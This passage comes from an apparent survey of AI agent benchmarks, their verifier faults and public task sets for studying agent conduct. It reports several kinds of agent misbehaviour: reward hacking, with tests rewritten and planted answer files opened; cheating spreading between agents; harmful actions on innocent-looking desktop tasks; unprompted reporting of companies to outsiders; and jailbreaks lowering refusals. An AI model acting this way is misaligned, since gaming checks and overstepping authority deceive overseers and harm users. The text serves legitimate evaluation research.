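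The best agent in the June 2026 paper, Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and passed 54.8% of the checkpoints by weight. Success rates fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes and none that take more than 163 minutes. Short tasks were often hard too. Only 11% of the tasks that take a person under half an hour were easy for agents. One reason is that agents work from occasional screenshots, so a pop-up that drifts across the screen has moved by the time they click on it.

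Scores have risen quickly since then. Claude Fable 5.1 leads Steel.dev's leaderboard, with 77.9% of the checkpoint score and 41.7% of tasks completed. Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading for that run, so it isn't strictly comparable with the June results. An agent from Simular, a company that helped build the benchmark, earned 73.0% of the checkpoint score and completed 28.25% of tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, but only on a subset of the tasks.

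*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) groups its tasks into scenarios of one to five tasks that build on one another. In one scenario, the agent programs the board game Gomoku in five stages, each adding features to the code from the stage before. A script then opens the game, clicks on the board and records the screen, and two models score the code and the recording. The averages of 90 tool calls and a million tokens are for a whole scenario, so a single task takes about 21 calls and 230,000 tokens on average.

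When an agent scores below 60% on an AgencyBench task, a simulated user tells it which rubric items it missed and why. Four experts rated this feedback's agreement with explanations written by other experts at 4.69 on a scale of 0 to 5. Few real clients could list defects so exactly, so an agent would probably do worse with an ordinary client. GPT-5.2 had the highest average score, 56.5%, in January 2026. All the models compared are now several generations old.

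*Agents' Last Exam* covers by far the widest range of work, with tasks from 55 fields, from radiology to factory planning. Thirteen of the fields appear in none of the 16 earlier benchmarks that Sun and colleagues examined. In one manufacturing task, the agent opens a model of a plastic mold, sets the pressures and temperatures, runs a simulation and reports the results, which must fall within 1% of hidden reference values. Opus 4.7 set up the simulation correctly but estimated some values instead of reading them from the finished run, and scored 0.48 out of 1.

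When Opus 4.7 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, about three-quarters of its failures came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Agents often wrote their own scripts instead of using the specialist's software. In June 2026, the best combination of model and harness, GPT-5.5 in Codex, fully passed 24% of the public tasks and none of the hardest 38. On version 1.1, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5%, Fable 5.2 at 46.9% and Qwen 4 at 46.7%. The top pass rate has roughly doubled within months, though changes between the two versions may account for part of the rise.

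ThinkingBox, described in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), has many short tasks instead of a few long ones. Its 507 workflows cover five areas, including retail, car insurance and a bank's internal IT support. For example, a bank employee may ask for access to an application. The agent has to look up the employee's role, existing access and approvals, and the verifier fails any agent that grants an extra privilege or changes an unrelated record. The company policies are 945 to 3,684 words long. The simulated user gives some facts only if the agent asks.

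Each model attempted every ThinkingBox task twenty times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and completed 47.5% of the tasks all twenty times. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, succeeded in 51.7% of runs but completed only 10.9% of the tasks all twenty times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of runs, seven points below the older GPT-5.4. Nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's failures involved tool errors or failed lookups that it didn't recover from.

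*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes ClawMark and WildClawBench. ClawMark tasks last several simulated days, and the services change between turns. WildClawBench runs agents in the harnesses that people actually use. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) has 46 command-line tasks with partial credit, in fields including climate science and chip design.

### What each kind of verifier gets wrong

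Checking the final state allows any valid method and gives the same result every time, but it can pass bad work if the checks are incomplete. The *OSWorld 2.0* paper describes a task that asks for the shortest walking route, but the verifier checks only the stops along the way, so an agent could submit a driving route and pass. In another task, GPT-5.5 had to play a simple browser game that tests quick reactions. It inserted a script that read the screen and pressed the keys, and it reached the required score without showing the skill the task was meant to measure.

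State checks can also mark good work as wrong. In a visa task, Opus 4.7 found that a bank certificate showed $12,000 when the program cost $18,000, asked the user for a new certificate and submitted the application. It still lost points because of how the scoring code compared the answers. A review by GPT-5.5, checked by people, found signs in 31% to 43% of runs, depending on the model, that the visible state might not match the recorded or scored state. That figure includes expired sessions and resets as well as errors in the scoring code.

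In *OSWorld 2.0*, harm outside the listed checks doesn't affect the score. One agent pushed code that still contained a secret key to a shared repository. Another downloaded 372 MB of audio files with only 398 MB of disk space left. The benchmark reports such side effects separately for some tasks. In ThinkingBox, side effects count toward the result, so an agent fails if it does the job but also damages another record.

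Rubrics divide a task into items and give credit for each. The resulting scores show the difference between an agent that nearly finished and one that did nothing, but partial credit can make near-misses look better than they are. On *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial scores, 49.5% and 48.9%, yet Opus completed 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 only 13.0%. The completion rate matters more to someone who needs an expense claim submitted. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, charts only complete successes and keeps the partial scores in its data.

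Some rubrics have the opposite problem. *Agents' Last Exam* often gives an agent no points unless it meets certain conditions. In a music task, Opus 4.7 exported a transcription as a MIDI file, but reviewers couldn't confirm that it had produced the required printed score and screenshot. The agent therefore received zero points, and the verifier never compared the notes.

The sets also define "passing" differently. An AgencyBench task requires 60% of the rubric score, a *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* task requires 95% of the available reward, and an *OSWorld 2.0* task requires every checkpoint to succeed. So pass rates from these sets can't be compared directly, even for the same model.

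Model judges can assess things that a simple program can't, such as whether an edited image looks right or an e-mail suits its reader, but their mistakes are hard to predict. The *OSWorld 2.0* team compared four judges with human labels on 60 saved states from 20 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the human labels on 98.5% of the checkpoints, and GPT-5.4, at medium effort, on 93.0%. Judges did better on text than on images. Li, Shi and colleagues report a kappa of 0.93 between their judges and human scorers on 50 AgencyBench tasks, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

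Even a small judge error rate matters when every checkpoint has to succeed. If three of a task's checkpoints depend on a judge and its errors are independent, a judge that is right 98.5% of the time makes at least one error on about 4% of tasks. At 93%, it does so on about 20%. The choice of judge can therefore shift a strict score by several points, and teams use different judges. The paper used Sonnet 4.6, while Anthropic used Opus 4.8 to grade Fable 5.1. In *LongHorizon-Harness*, the same Qwen model did the tasks, played the user and judged part of the results, so the judge may miss the same mistakes as the agent.

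Builders reduce these errors by giving judges less to decide. Sun and colleagues reject any task whose only proposed test is asking a model whether the result looks right. When they need a judge, it answers narrow yes-or-no questions, and a program adds up the answers. Repeated runs also help catch broken verifiers. Qwen3.8-27B passed 89% of the 507 ThinkingBox tasks at least once in twenty attempts, so at least 453 have a solution that the verifier accepts.

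### What construction took

*OSWorld 2.0* lists 36 people, ten of them advisers. The twelve core contributors each prepared at least five tasks, and many also rebuilt websites or ran experiments. About 25 people worked on the 108 tasks, an average of four or five each. The reimbursement task uses receipts from November 2025 and was first released on June 24, 2026, so it was made and published in less than eight months.

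More than 250 experts contributed to *Agents' Last Exam*, alongside an organizing team of 32 and a 15-member advisory committee. Outside experts submitted 960 of the 1,490 tasks, and the team commissioned the other 530. At the time of the paper, 323 tasks were still waiting for a final check. The team keeps 1,017 finished tasks private and plans to move some into the public set over time, so most of the tasks are not yet available to other researchers.

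AgencyBench took 20 experts to write and four more to review, and all the reviewers had to agree before a task entered the set. Smaller groups can build large sets if the tasks share an environment. ThinkingBox has 14 authors, four of whom did the work as Microsoft interns. About a hundred of its tasks share each company's tools and policy, so a new task mainly needs new records, a new request and new checks. OSWorld 2.0 has far less to reuse, since 30 of its applications and websites appear in only one task each.

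Task sets still need corrections after release. The July 2025 repair of the original OSWorld, more than a year after the benchmark appeared, fixed more than 300 faults, according to gentic.news. *OSWorld 2.0* keeps its tasks, websites, scoring code and virtual machine unchanged within each release and publishes corrections as a new release. The second release came out on August 8, 2026, six weeks after the first, and scores from the two are not strictly comparable.

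## Public task sets for studying conduct

Most of the task sets described so far measure whether an agent finishes its job. Researchers who study conduct want to know whether it reports honestly, stays within its authority, cheats when it can't succeed, or does things nobody asked for. Sandbox benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench generally treat safety as a secondary metric, as *Safactory* (2025) notes, so several groups have built separate task sets for conduct.

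A task set for studying conduct has to give the agent a chance and a reason to misbehave. In the October expense claims, for example, the agent's login might let it approve claims above its limit. A written rule forbids this, but the only manager who can approve those claims is away until after payday. The set also needs ordinary versions of the same tasks, here with the manager at her desk. Otherwise, a researcher can't tell whether an agent that left a large claim unpaid was respecting its limit or couldn't work the application. Someone also has to label what happened during the run, because an agent that approved the claim and then reversed the approval would leave the same final state as one that never touched it.

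### Harmful requests

In the simplest design, the user asks the agent for something it should refuse. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) contains 110 such requests in 11 categories, including fraud and harassment. Each request has four versions, with more or less detail and with or without a hint. One request is for a fake passport, and to fulfil it the agent has to search the dark web, open a seller's page and e-mail an order. The tools are simulated and return prepared text. A program checks whether the agent used the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. A model judge decides only whether the agent asked for the passport in the e-mail.

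Every harmful request has a harmless counterpart. In this case, the harmless version asks the agent to find the consulate's website and report a lost passport. Comparing results on the two versions helps separate an agent's willingness to carry out harmful requests from its skill at the tasks. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85% of the harmful requests. When the researchers added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training, it refused 17%. It scored 82% on the requests it didn't refuse, the same as on the harmless tasks, so the jailbreak had not made it less competent.

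OS-Harm tests agents that operate a desktop computer, partly by giving them openly malicious requests. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own set, OS-Blind, in which every instruction is harmless. Across six agents, the rate of harm was 3.8 times as high on OS-Blind. The two sets contain different tasks, but the rate of harm also fell substantially when the researchers rewrote OS-Blind's instructions to be openly malicious. Agents that refuse openly malicious requests may therefore still do harm when a request looks innocent.

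### Harmless requests with unsafe options

OS-Blind has 300 desktop tasks, which took experts more than 1,000 hours to build. In one type, the user asks the agent to forward a document to someone outside the company, and the document turns out to contain confidential login details. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did harm in at least one of three runs on 73% of the tasks. An agent that did harm in only a third of its runs would score about 70% by this measure. When agents refused, they usually did so in the first few steps, and they seldom reconsidered once a task was under way.

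*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) has 356 tasks, some with harmless requests and others with malicious ones. The agents use a real command line, file system and browser, and exchange messages with simulated colleagues. In one task, the agent must add a function that calls an outside service using a secret key. The project has a settings file for such keys, but GPT-4o pasted the key into the code, which is quicker but lets anyone who can read the code copy it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved unsafely in 30% of the tasks with malicious users, but in 86% of those with harmless requests and no scheming colleague.

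Many agents failed before they reached the unsafe option, for example because they couldn't log in to a website. Researchers have to exclude these runs, or they will mistake incompetence for good conduct. DeepSeek-R1 behaved unsafely in 32% of all tasks and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 31%, but R1 failed early more often. Among the tasks in which the agent reached the unsafe option, R1 behaved unsafely in 63% and Sonnet in 51%.

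The researchers labeled each run in two ways. A program checked the final state for damage, and GPT-4.1 read the whole trajectory and decided whether the agent had failed early, acted safely, attempted the unsafe act or completed it. For o3-mini, GPT-4.1 found unsafe behavior in 73% of the relevant runs and the program in only 32%, because the program couldn't detect failed attempts. But in a sample of GPT-4o's runs, human experts labeled 72% unsafe and GPT-4.1 labeled only 36%. GPT-4.1 often missed cases where the agent never said it agreed to a bad request but made the tool calls anyway.

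Judges can do better when they have less to interpret. Ding and colleagues listed the harmful outcomes for each task, and their judge agreed with human experts at a kappa of 0.95 for one agent and 0.86 for another.

### Tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating

Another way to avoid relying on a judge is to use tests that can't be passed honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in ordinary programming tasks so that they contradict the task descriptions. One problem asks for a function that counts certain integers within a range. For one input, the right answer is 2, but the altered test expects 3. The instructions tell the agent to follow the description and to stop if a test contradicts it, so an agent that passes every test has almost certainly broken the rules. The unaltered tasks are used for comparison.

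The set contains 103 short problems and 349 larger ones from SWE-bench, each altered in two ways. When one expected value in the tests was wrong, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but on only 2.9% of the short problems. Some agents rewrote the tests, while others wrote code that checked for the tested input or counted calls to a function so that it could return different answers for the same input. In one run, GPT-5 created a value that counted as equal to any text.

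More capable models generally cheated more, which is the inverse scaling that UK AISI wants its alignment problems to show. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

The prompt's wording had a large effect on cheating. On short problems with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated up to 92% of the time under looser prompts and 1% of the time under the strictest. The loosest prompt told agents to follow the description and pass all the tests. Doing both was impossible, so writing code to fit the tests was arguably one way to obey. Letting GPT-5 stop and ask for a person also reduced its cheating, from 54% to 9% on the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests.

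Because the cheating is clear-cut, researchers can also use the recordings to test other detection methods. Claude models acting as monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems, but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) adds a folder with the reference solution and the hidden tests to each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, which can still be solved without this shortcut. A program records whether the agent opens these files but misses any other form of cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had earlier applied the same method to text games. With no warning, five agents opened the files in 23% to 48% of runs. When a prompt told them to avoid unintended ways of solving the task, four opened the files about half as often, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 48% to 60%.

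Some agents that opened the folder arguably did nothing wrong. The note inside, as printed in the paper, explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The program counts that run the same as one in which an agent copies the solution and doesn't disclose it. A study of honesty would need to label the two differently.

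Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models on two other tests of cheating, ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of ImpossibleBench tasks and on at most 2% of EvilGenie tasks. Of the four, GLM-5.2 used the planted shortcut most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench. A model's cheating rate on one set is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another.

### Scenarios written by an auditing model

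The designs above require people to build or adapt each situation. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, leaves most of this work to a language model. A researcher writes a seed instruction, typically a paragraph describing a situation to explore. An auditor model then plans the scenario, writes the background instructions for the model under test (the target), plays the user, and invents tools and their outputs. If the target resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model scores the finished transcript.

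Anthropic used Petri to study whether agents report wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. In these scenarios, an agent at a fictional company has a routine job, such as summarizing documents for a meeting, and there is evidence of wrongdoing deep in the files. The researchers changed one feature at a time and found that models reported less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act or when the company's leaders weren't involved in the wrongdoing. Some models tried to report companies for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy or releasing clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that these models may have been following a familiar kind of story more than trying to prevent harm.

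Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, and UK AISI uses it to test whether models sabotage AI research. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documents the current version, which has more than 170 seeds and 38 qualities that the judge can score, with a written justification for each score. A full run typically takes a few hours. Anthropic also describes a companion tool, Bloom, which generates many scenarios around one chosen behavior.

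A Petri seed is less fixed than a benchmark task, because two models given the same seed may face different conversations. The auditor also makes up the tools' replies, so an agent's actions, such as deleting a file, are only simulated. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many seeds could bring out a given behavior, which is a largely arbitrary choice.

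### How long the tasks are

These sets are public, but their tasks are short.

| Set | Year | Situations | Length of one run | Public material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 2024 | 440 requests | 3.5 tool functions needed on average | 308 requests |
| OpenAgentSafety | 2025 | 356 tasks | No step count given | Tasks and code |
| ImpossibleBench | 2025 | 452 problems, each altered in two ways | At most 10 to 50 turns | Tasks and code |
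| Petri | 2025, updated 2026 | More than 170 seeds | At most 30 turns by default | Seeds and tool |
| OS-Blind | 2026 | 300 tasks | At most 15 or 20 steps for single agents | Tasks and code |
| Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench | 2026 | 89 tasks | 5 minutes or less of model time for 40 tasks | Tasks and 2,225 recorded runs |

Tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, by contrast, can take hundreds of tool calls. Short tasks are enough to study some temptations. In Roth and colleagues' recordings, half of the agents that used the planted shortcut did so in the first quarter of the run. But other temptations develop out of the work. In Rahman and colleagues' recordings, for example, an agent deleted irreplaceable data only after it ran out of disk space. Such a situation is unlikely to arise in tasks limited to 20 steps.

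### Cheating that spreads between agents

The sets above mostly test one agent at a time, though agents increasingly work in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) uses problems from ImpossibleBench to study how cheating spreads within groups, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had up to 20 tool calls to solve a programming problem. The instructions told the agent not to bypass the tests, and to write "ABORT" and explain if it couldn't do the task as specified.

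When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' code that showed which submissions an automatic check had accepted. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even without a cheat to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 who were not told this.

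Rejecting cheats gave limited protection against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before the system had accepted a cheat. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on later work. They cheated on 70% of second problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents who had seen no teammates' work.

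Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on labels, because agents were not assigned cheating neighbors purely at random.

About 80% of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it saw an accepted cheat. All the problems came from one small pool, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The study is strong evidence that exposure can increase cheating, but it doesn't show how often a first cheat occurs in teams doing real work.

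ImpossibleBench is public, so other researchers can already download the problems. In a November 20 preprint, Vaid promises to release the planted records, each agent's results and the code with the published article. Full transcripts aren't on that list, so it is unclear whether outsiders will be able to read the runs.

### How many runs a rare behavior needs

If an agent misbehaves in a proportion *p* of its runs, independently each time, the probability of at least one case in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, as with pass@k. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, a researcher needs ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*) runs, or roughly 3/*p*.

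| True rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one case | Chance of seeing one in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1% |

If an agent shows a behavior in one of every 1,000 runs on average, running it once on each of 100 long tasks would miss the behavior about 90% of the time. Even if the behavior appeared in none of the 100 runs, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. At that rate, a company that ran the agent 10,000 times a month might have 300 incidents.

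The researcher could run each task thirty times, for 3,000 runs in total. Roth and colleagues paid about $2,500 for 2,225 runs, so 3,000 similar runs would cost about $3,400. At the cost per goal of *SWE-Milestone*, 3,000 attempts would cost about $15,000. Comparing two models takes far more runs. If one model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs and the other twice, a researcher needs about 23,500 runs of each for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

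Thirty runs of each of a hundred tasks are also less useful than single runs of 3,000 different tasks. If one situation in 1,000 reliably triggers a behavior, a set of a hundred tasks has only a 10% chance of containing that situation, however often the researcher repeats the set. In Vaid's networks, cheating reached 30% of agents on one problem when the honest ones gave no warnings, while all 3,055 agents followed the rule on another. Someone who had tested only the second problem might have concluded that these agents cheat less than once in 1,000 runs.

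### What contrived temptations can show

Conduct sets reduce the number of runs needed by making misbehavior more likely. If a temptation raises the rate from one in 1,000 to one in 20, 59 runs give a 95% chance of seeing the misbehavior at least once. But the results may reveal little about ordinary use, because few real workdays combine an absent manager, an urgent payment and a login with too much power. The reports about sugar in candy suggest that some agents respond to the conventions of a story, and on ImpossibleBench a small change in wording nearly eliminated a behavior.

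More natural wording may not solve this. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that better user prompts did not make whole audits harder to distinguish from real conversations. The harmful scenarios and the unnatural course of the conversations still made the audits recognizable. An agent that recognizes a test may behave differently in it.

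Ordinary tasks reveal the more common kinds of misconduct, as Rahman and colleagues' recordings show. But rarer and more serious misconduct, such as sabotaging a safety test, might never appear in a natural sample that a university could afford. Finding no misconduct in such a sample would therefore be weak evidence that the agent is safe. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* raises a similar question about laboratory tests: what would justify widely deploying a model that could do extreme harm but generally avoids it in controlled settings?

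A contrived test can at least show that a model is capable of a kind of misconduct. Anthropic argues that individual transcripts of concerning behavior deserve investigation whatever the average scores are. Estimating how often the behavior occurs in real use requires both its rate in the test and how often the tempting situation arises. If an agent cheats on 30% of tasks with faulty tests, and one real task in 500 has a faulty test, it would cheat about six times in 10,000 tasks. The estimate holds only if the agent behaves the same way in the test as in real use.

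More lifelike temptations bring the test closer to that condition, but they can also make it less efficient. When Anthropic revised Petri's scenarios so that opportunities for misconduct came later and among more routine material, some models overlooked them. In those runs, the models never decided whether to misbehave, so researchers need more runs to observe the same number of decisions.

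## Surveys of what public benchmarks cover and how sound they are

Lacoste and colleagues counted more than 300 agent benchmarks, but their count doesn't show which kinds of work the benchmarks cover or whether their scores are right. Other researchers have compared benchmark tasks with the work people do, and have audited tasks and verifiers for faults.

### Which kinds of work the tasks cover

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (March 2026), Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford compared 43 agent benchmarks, totaling 72,342 tasks, to the US labor market. Using O\*NET, a US government database of 1,016 occupations, they sorted work into 23 job families, such as business and financial operations, and 41 activities (which they call "skills"), such as getting information. They used GPT-5 to label each task, based on its instructions, with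 every branch of the two classifications that applied.

The model read only 10,288 of the tasks. Some benchmarks contain thousands of similar tasks, and three of them (ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop) account for 68% of the total, so the researchers drew tasks in small batches until new ones added little. This left most large benchmarks with 300 tasks each. As a result, the mapping reflects how many benchmarks address a field more than how many tasks do.

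People agreed with about nine in ten of the model's matches, but the paper gives two different accounts of this check. The main text reports a sample of 90 tasks and two annotators, with agreement of 90.9% on work domains and 89.3% on skills. An appendix reports 20 tasks from each benchmark and three graduate students, with agreement of 92% and 93%. In that version, the students graded matches the model had already made, and seeing its answers may have made them more likely to agree. Some disagreements had no clear answer, such as whether building a music recommendation system counts as media work or computing.

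Coverage in this study means the share of branches that at least one task reaches. Together, the benchmarks reach 13 of the 23 job families (56.5% of the work domains) and 35 of the 41 skills (85.4%). A single task about expense claims would therefore cover business and financial operations, even if no task dealt with budgets, audits or tax. An uncovered family is not always a gap for software agents, since the classification includes physical work such as manufacturing.

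Even a benchmark that covers the right occupation may reveal little about how well an agent would do the job. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares one of its own tasks for news reporters with one from GDPval. In the GDPval task, the agent edits an article using a ready-made packet of sources. In the JobBench task, the agent has to compare several years of water-quality data with official guidance, find where pollution exceeded the limits, and prepare material for publication. Only the JobBench task tests cross-checking of sources, which reporters in a survey most wanted to delegate to AI.

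The number of matches in each field is more informative than coverage. Most are in computing and mathematics, which has 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of matches, architecture and engineering for 0.7%, and law for 0.3%, although the study estimates that 70% to 88% of the work in these fields is digital. The shares of matches are out of 19,179 examples, presumably because a task that matches several fields counts once in each. Management therefore has about 270 examples and law about 60. The matches are just as uneven across skills. Getting information and working with computers dominate, while dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs, barely appears.

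Benchmarks don't have to cover fields in proportion to employment, however. They need only enough good tasks in each field to measure how well agents do in it. Sixty tasks could be enough to estimate a success rate to within about 13 percentage points. But the legal examples come from benchmarks with different harnesses and scoring, and some may be only partly about law.

Only 8.5% of tasks involve more than three domains, and 27% need just one skill. In most fields other than computing, business and office work, the recorded tasks seldom had more than six distinct stages. Wang and colleagues think much of this pattern arises because benchmark builders favor work that is easy to describe and check.

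Choosing tasks by occupation widens coverage but leaves few tasks for each job. JobBench, which is based on a survey of more than 1,500 workers about the duties they would like AI to take over, has 130 tasks in 35 occupations, an average of fewer than four each. Annotators drafted the tasks and expanded them with AI assistance, and 71% of the candidate tasks passed the quality checks. In the harder half of the set, about half of the reference files are real public records and the rest are synthetic.

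Partial publication also limits what outsiders can study. Wang and colleagues could use only the 220 public tasks of GDPval's 1,320. Those tasks still covered more skills (24) than any other benchmark in the study, and tied with the question set GAIA for the most job families (11). The public set averages five tasks for each of GDPval's 44 occupations, compared with thirty in the full set. The mapping included only nine tasks from the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on paid remote-work projects. It is therefore a better guide to the tasks a university group can examine than to all the tasks that benchmark builders have made.

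### How closely benchmarks score a run

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) sorts 44 benchmarks from February 2023 to February 2026 by how often they score a run. Thirty score it once, at the end. Ten score milestones along the way, which in the expenses task might include finding the claim that the company already paid in September. Only four score every turn, and three of them date from 2023, before most of the long-horizon sets existed. The survey isn't exhaustive and focuses on capability rather than safety.

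A single verdict on a run doesn't show where it went wrong. This is a problem for Oh and colleagues, who want agents to recognize when they are likely to fail so that they can gather more information or ask for help. The researchers tested three ways of estimating an agent's uncertainty on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark. The estimates scored between 0.47 and 0.69 at predicting which runs would fail, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because τ²-bench has no labels for individual turns, the researchers couldn't check whether the estimates identified the turns where the agent was uncertain.

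Such labels are scarce partly because they take a lot of work to produce. A run can exceed a hundred steps, and an annotator may need a couple of hours to understand a task's rules. Some newer material helps, such as the checkpoints in *OSWorld 2.0*, which came out after the survey, and the step-by-step labels from Rahman and colleagues.

### Faulty tasks and verifiers

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist and applies it to ten popular benchmarks. It found that seven had tasks an agent could pass without the relevant skill or fail despite having it. Seven had verifiers that accepted failed work or rejected good work. All ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

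Some of these faults were large. In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that did nothing passed all of these tasks and scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o. In SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100% without doing any work. Faults also lowered scores. Changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks in the original OSWorld, which lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points.

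The checklist also helped repair CVE-Bench, a set of hacking tasks. For one kind of attack, the verifier looked for the command SLEEP in a database log but didn't check whether the database had executed it, so an agent could pass by writing the word anywhere in a query. Fixing this and other faults reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 public recordings of runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models judged every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed. The agent wasn't to blame in 23 runs (15.3%). In 16 of those, it had done the task but the verifier rejected the result. In the other seven, the task was broken. For example, one task asked for the battery percentage on a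 virtual machine with no battery data.

The error rate varied with the type of verifier. The reviewers found no errors in 24 runs on WorkArena, which checks database records, but found five in 23 runs on AssistantBench, where live search engines failed or required visitors to prove they were human. They didn't review any successful runs, so the study can't show whether these benchmarks underestimate agents overall.

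Three audits from 2026 tested the tasks and verifiers themselves: *Veritas*, *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, and *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues).

| Benchmark | Audit | Tasks examined | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | *Veritas* | 82 | 27 accept a wrong result or reject a correct one |
| DeepSWE (software) | *Veritas* | 106 | 36 give full marks to the reference solution with one piece removed |
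| MCP-Atlas (use of tools) | *Veritas* | 500 | 72 can get a different verdict for the same answer |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | *Veritas* | 66 | 6 accept a corrupted output |
| AutoLab | *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* | 36 | 24 contain a shortcut that could affect the score |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published research) | Nadgir and colleagues | 45 | 15 errors in tasks; 20 tasks with shortcuts |

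These numbers don't measure how wrong the published scores are. Auditors found many of the faults by building wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and ordinary agents may never submit such answers. Similarly, a shortcut raises a score only if an agent uses it. The audits also count different things, so their rates can't be averaged into a general fault rate.

Some faults in a benchmark become visible only when agents improve. Nadgir and colleagues found many of the problems in CORE-Bench Hard by reading the logs of strong agents, because weaker agents hadn't got far enough to reach the errors or exploit the shortcuts. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) likewise argues that a single human review is not enough for as long as a benchmark is in use.

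Faults also distort the scores of strong agents more. Suppose the verifier rejects every correct solution on 5% of tasks. An agent that can solve half of all tasks loses 2.5 percentage points, and about one in twenty of its recorded failures is actually a correct solution. An agent that can solve 95% loses 4.75 points, and almost half of its recorded failures are actually correct solutions. The difference between two leading agents may then depend on how they handle broken tasks.

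### Repeated repairs to SWE-bench

The SWE-bench family of coding benchmarks has been repaired several times. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 original problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, covering 138 of the 500 that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), or at least 16% of the full set.

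Most of the faulty tests required something that the description didn't mention. One task is to make a diagram tool use Python's type hints, but the tests import a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. This can happen because programmers write tests to check one particular change, not every possible solution.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation five months later, in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigating agents, supervised by a researcher, judged 200 of them broken, while teams of five engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The engineers were more than twice as likely as the agents to choose weak tests,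 which let incomplete solutions pass, as a task's main fault.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, changing or removing 66% of the set. This figure is far above OpenAI's partly because it includes 223 tasks in which only the grading files changed, for example to stop the verifier from running irrelevant tests. Without those, the total would be 257 tasks, close to the engineers' 249.

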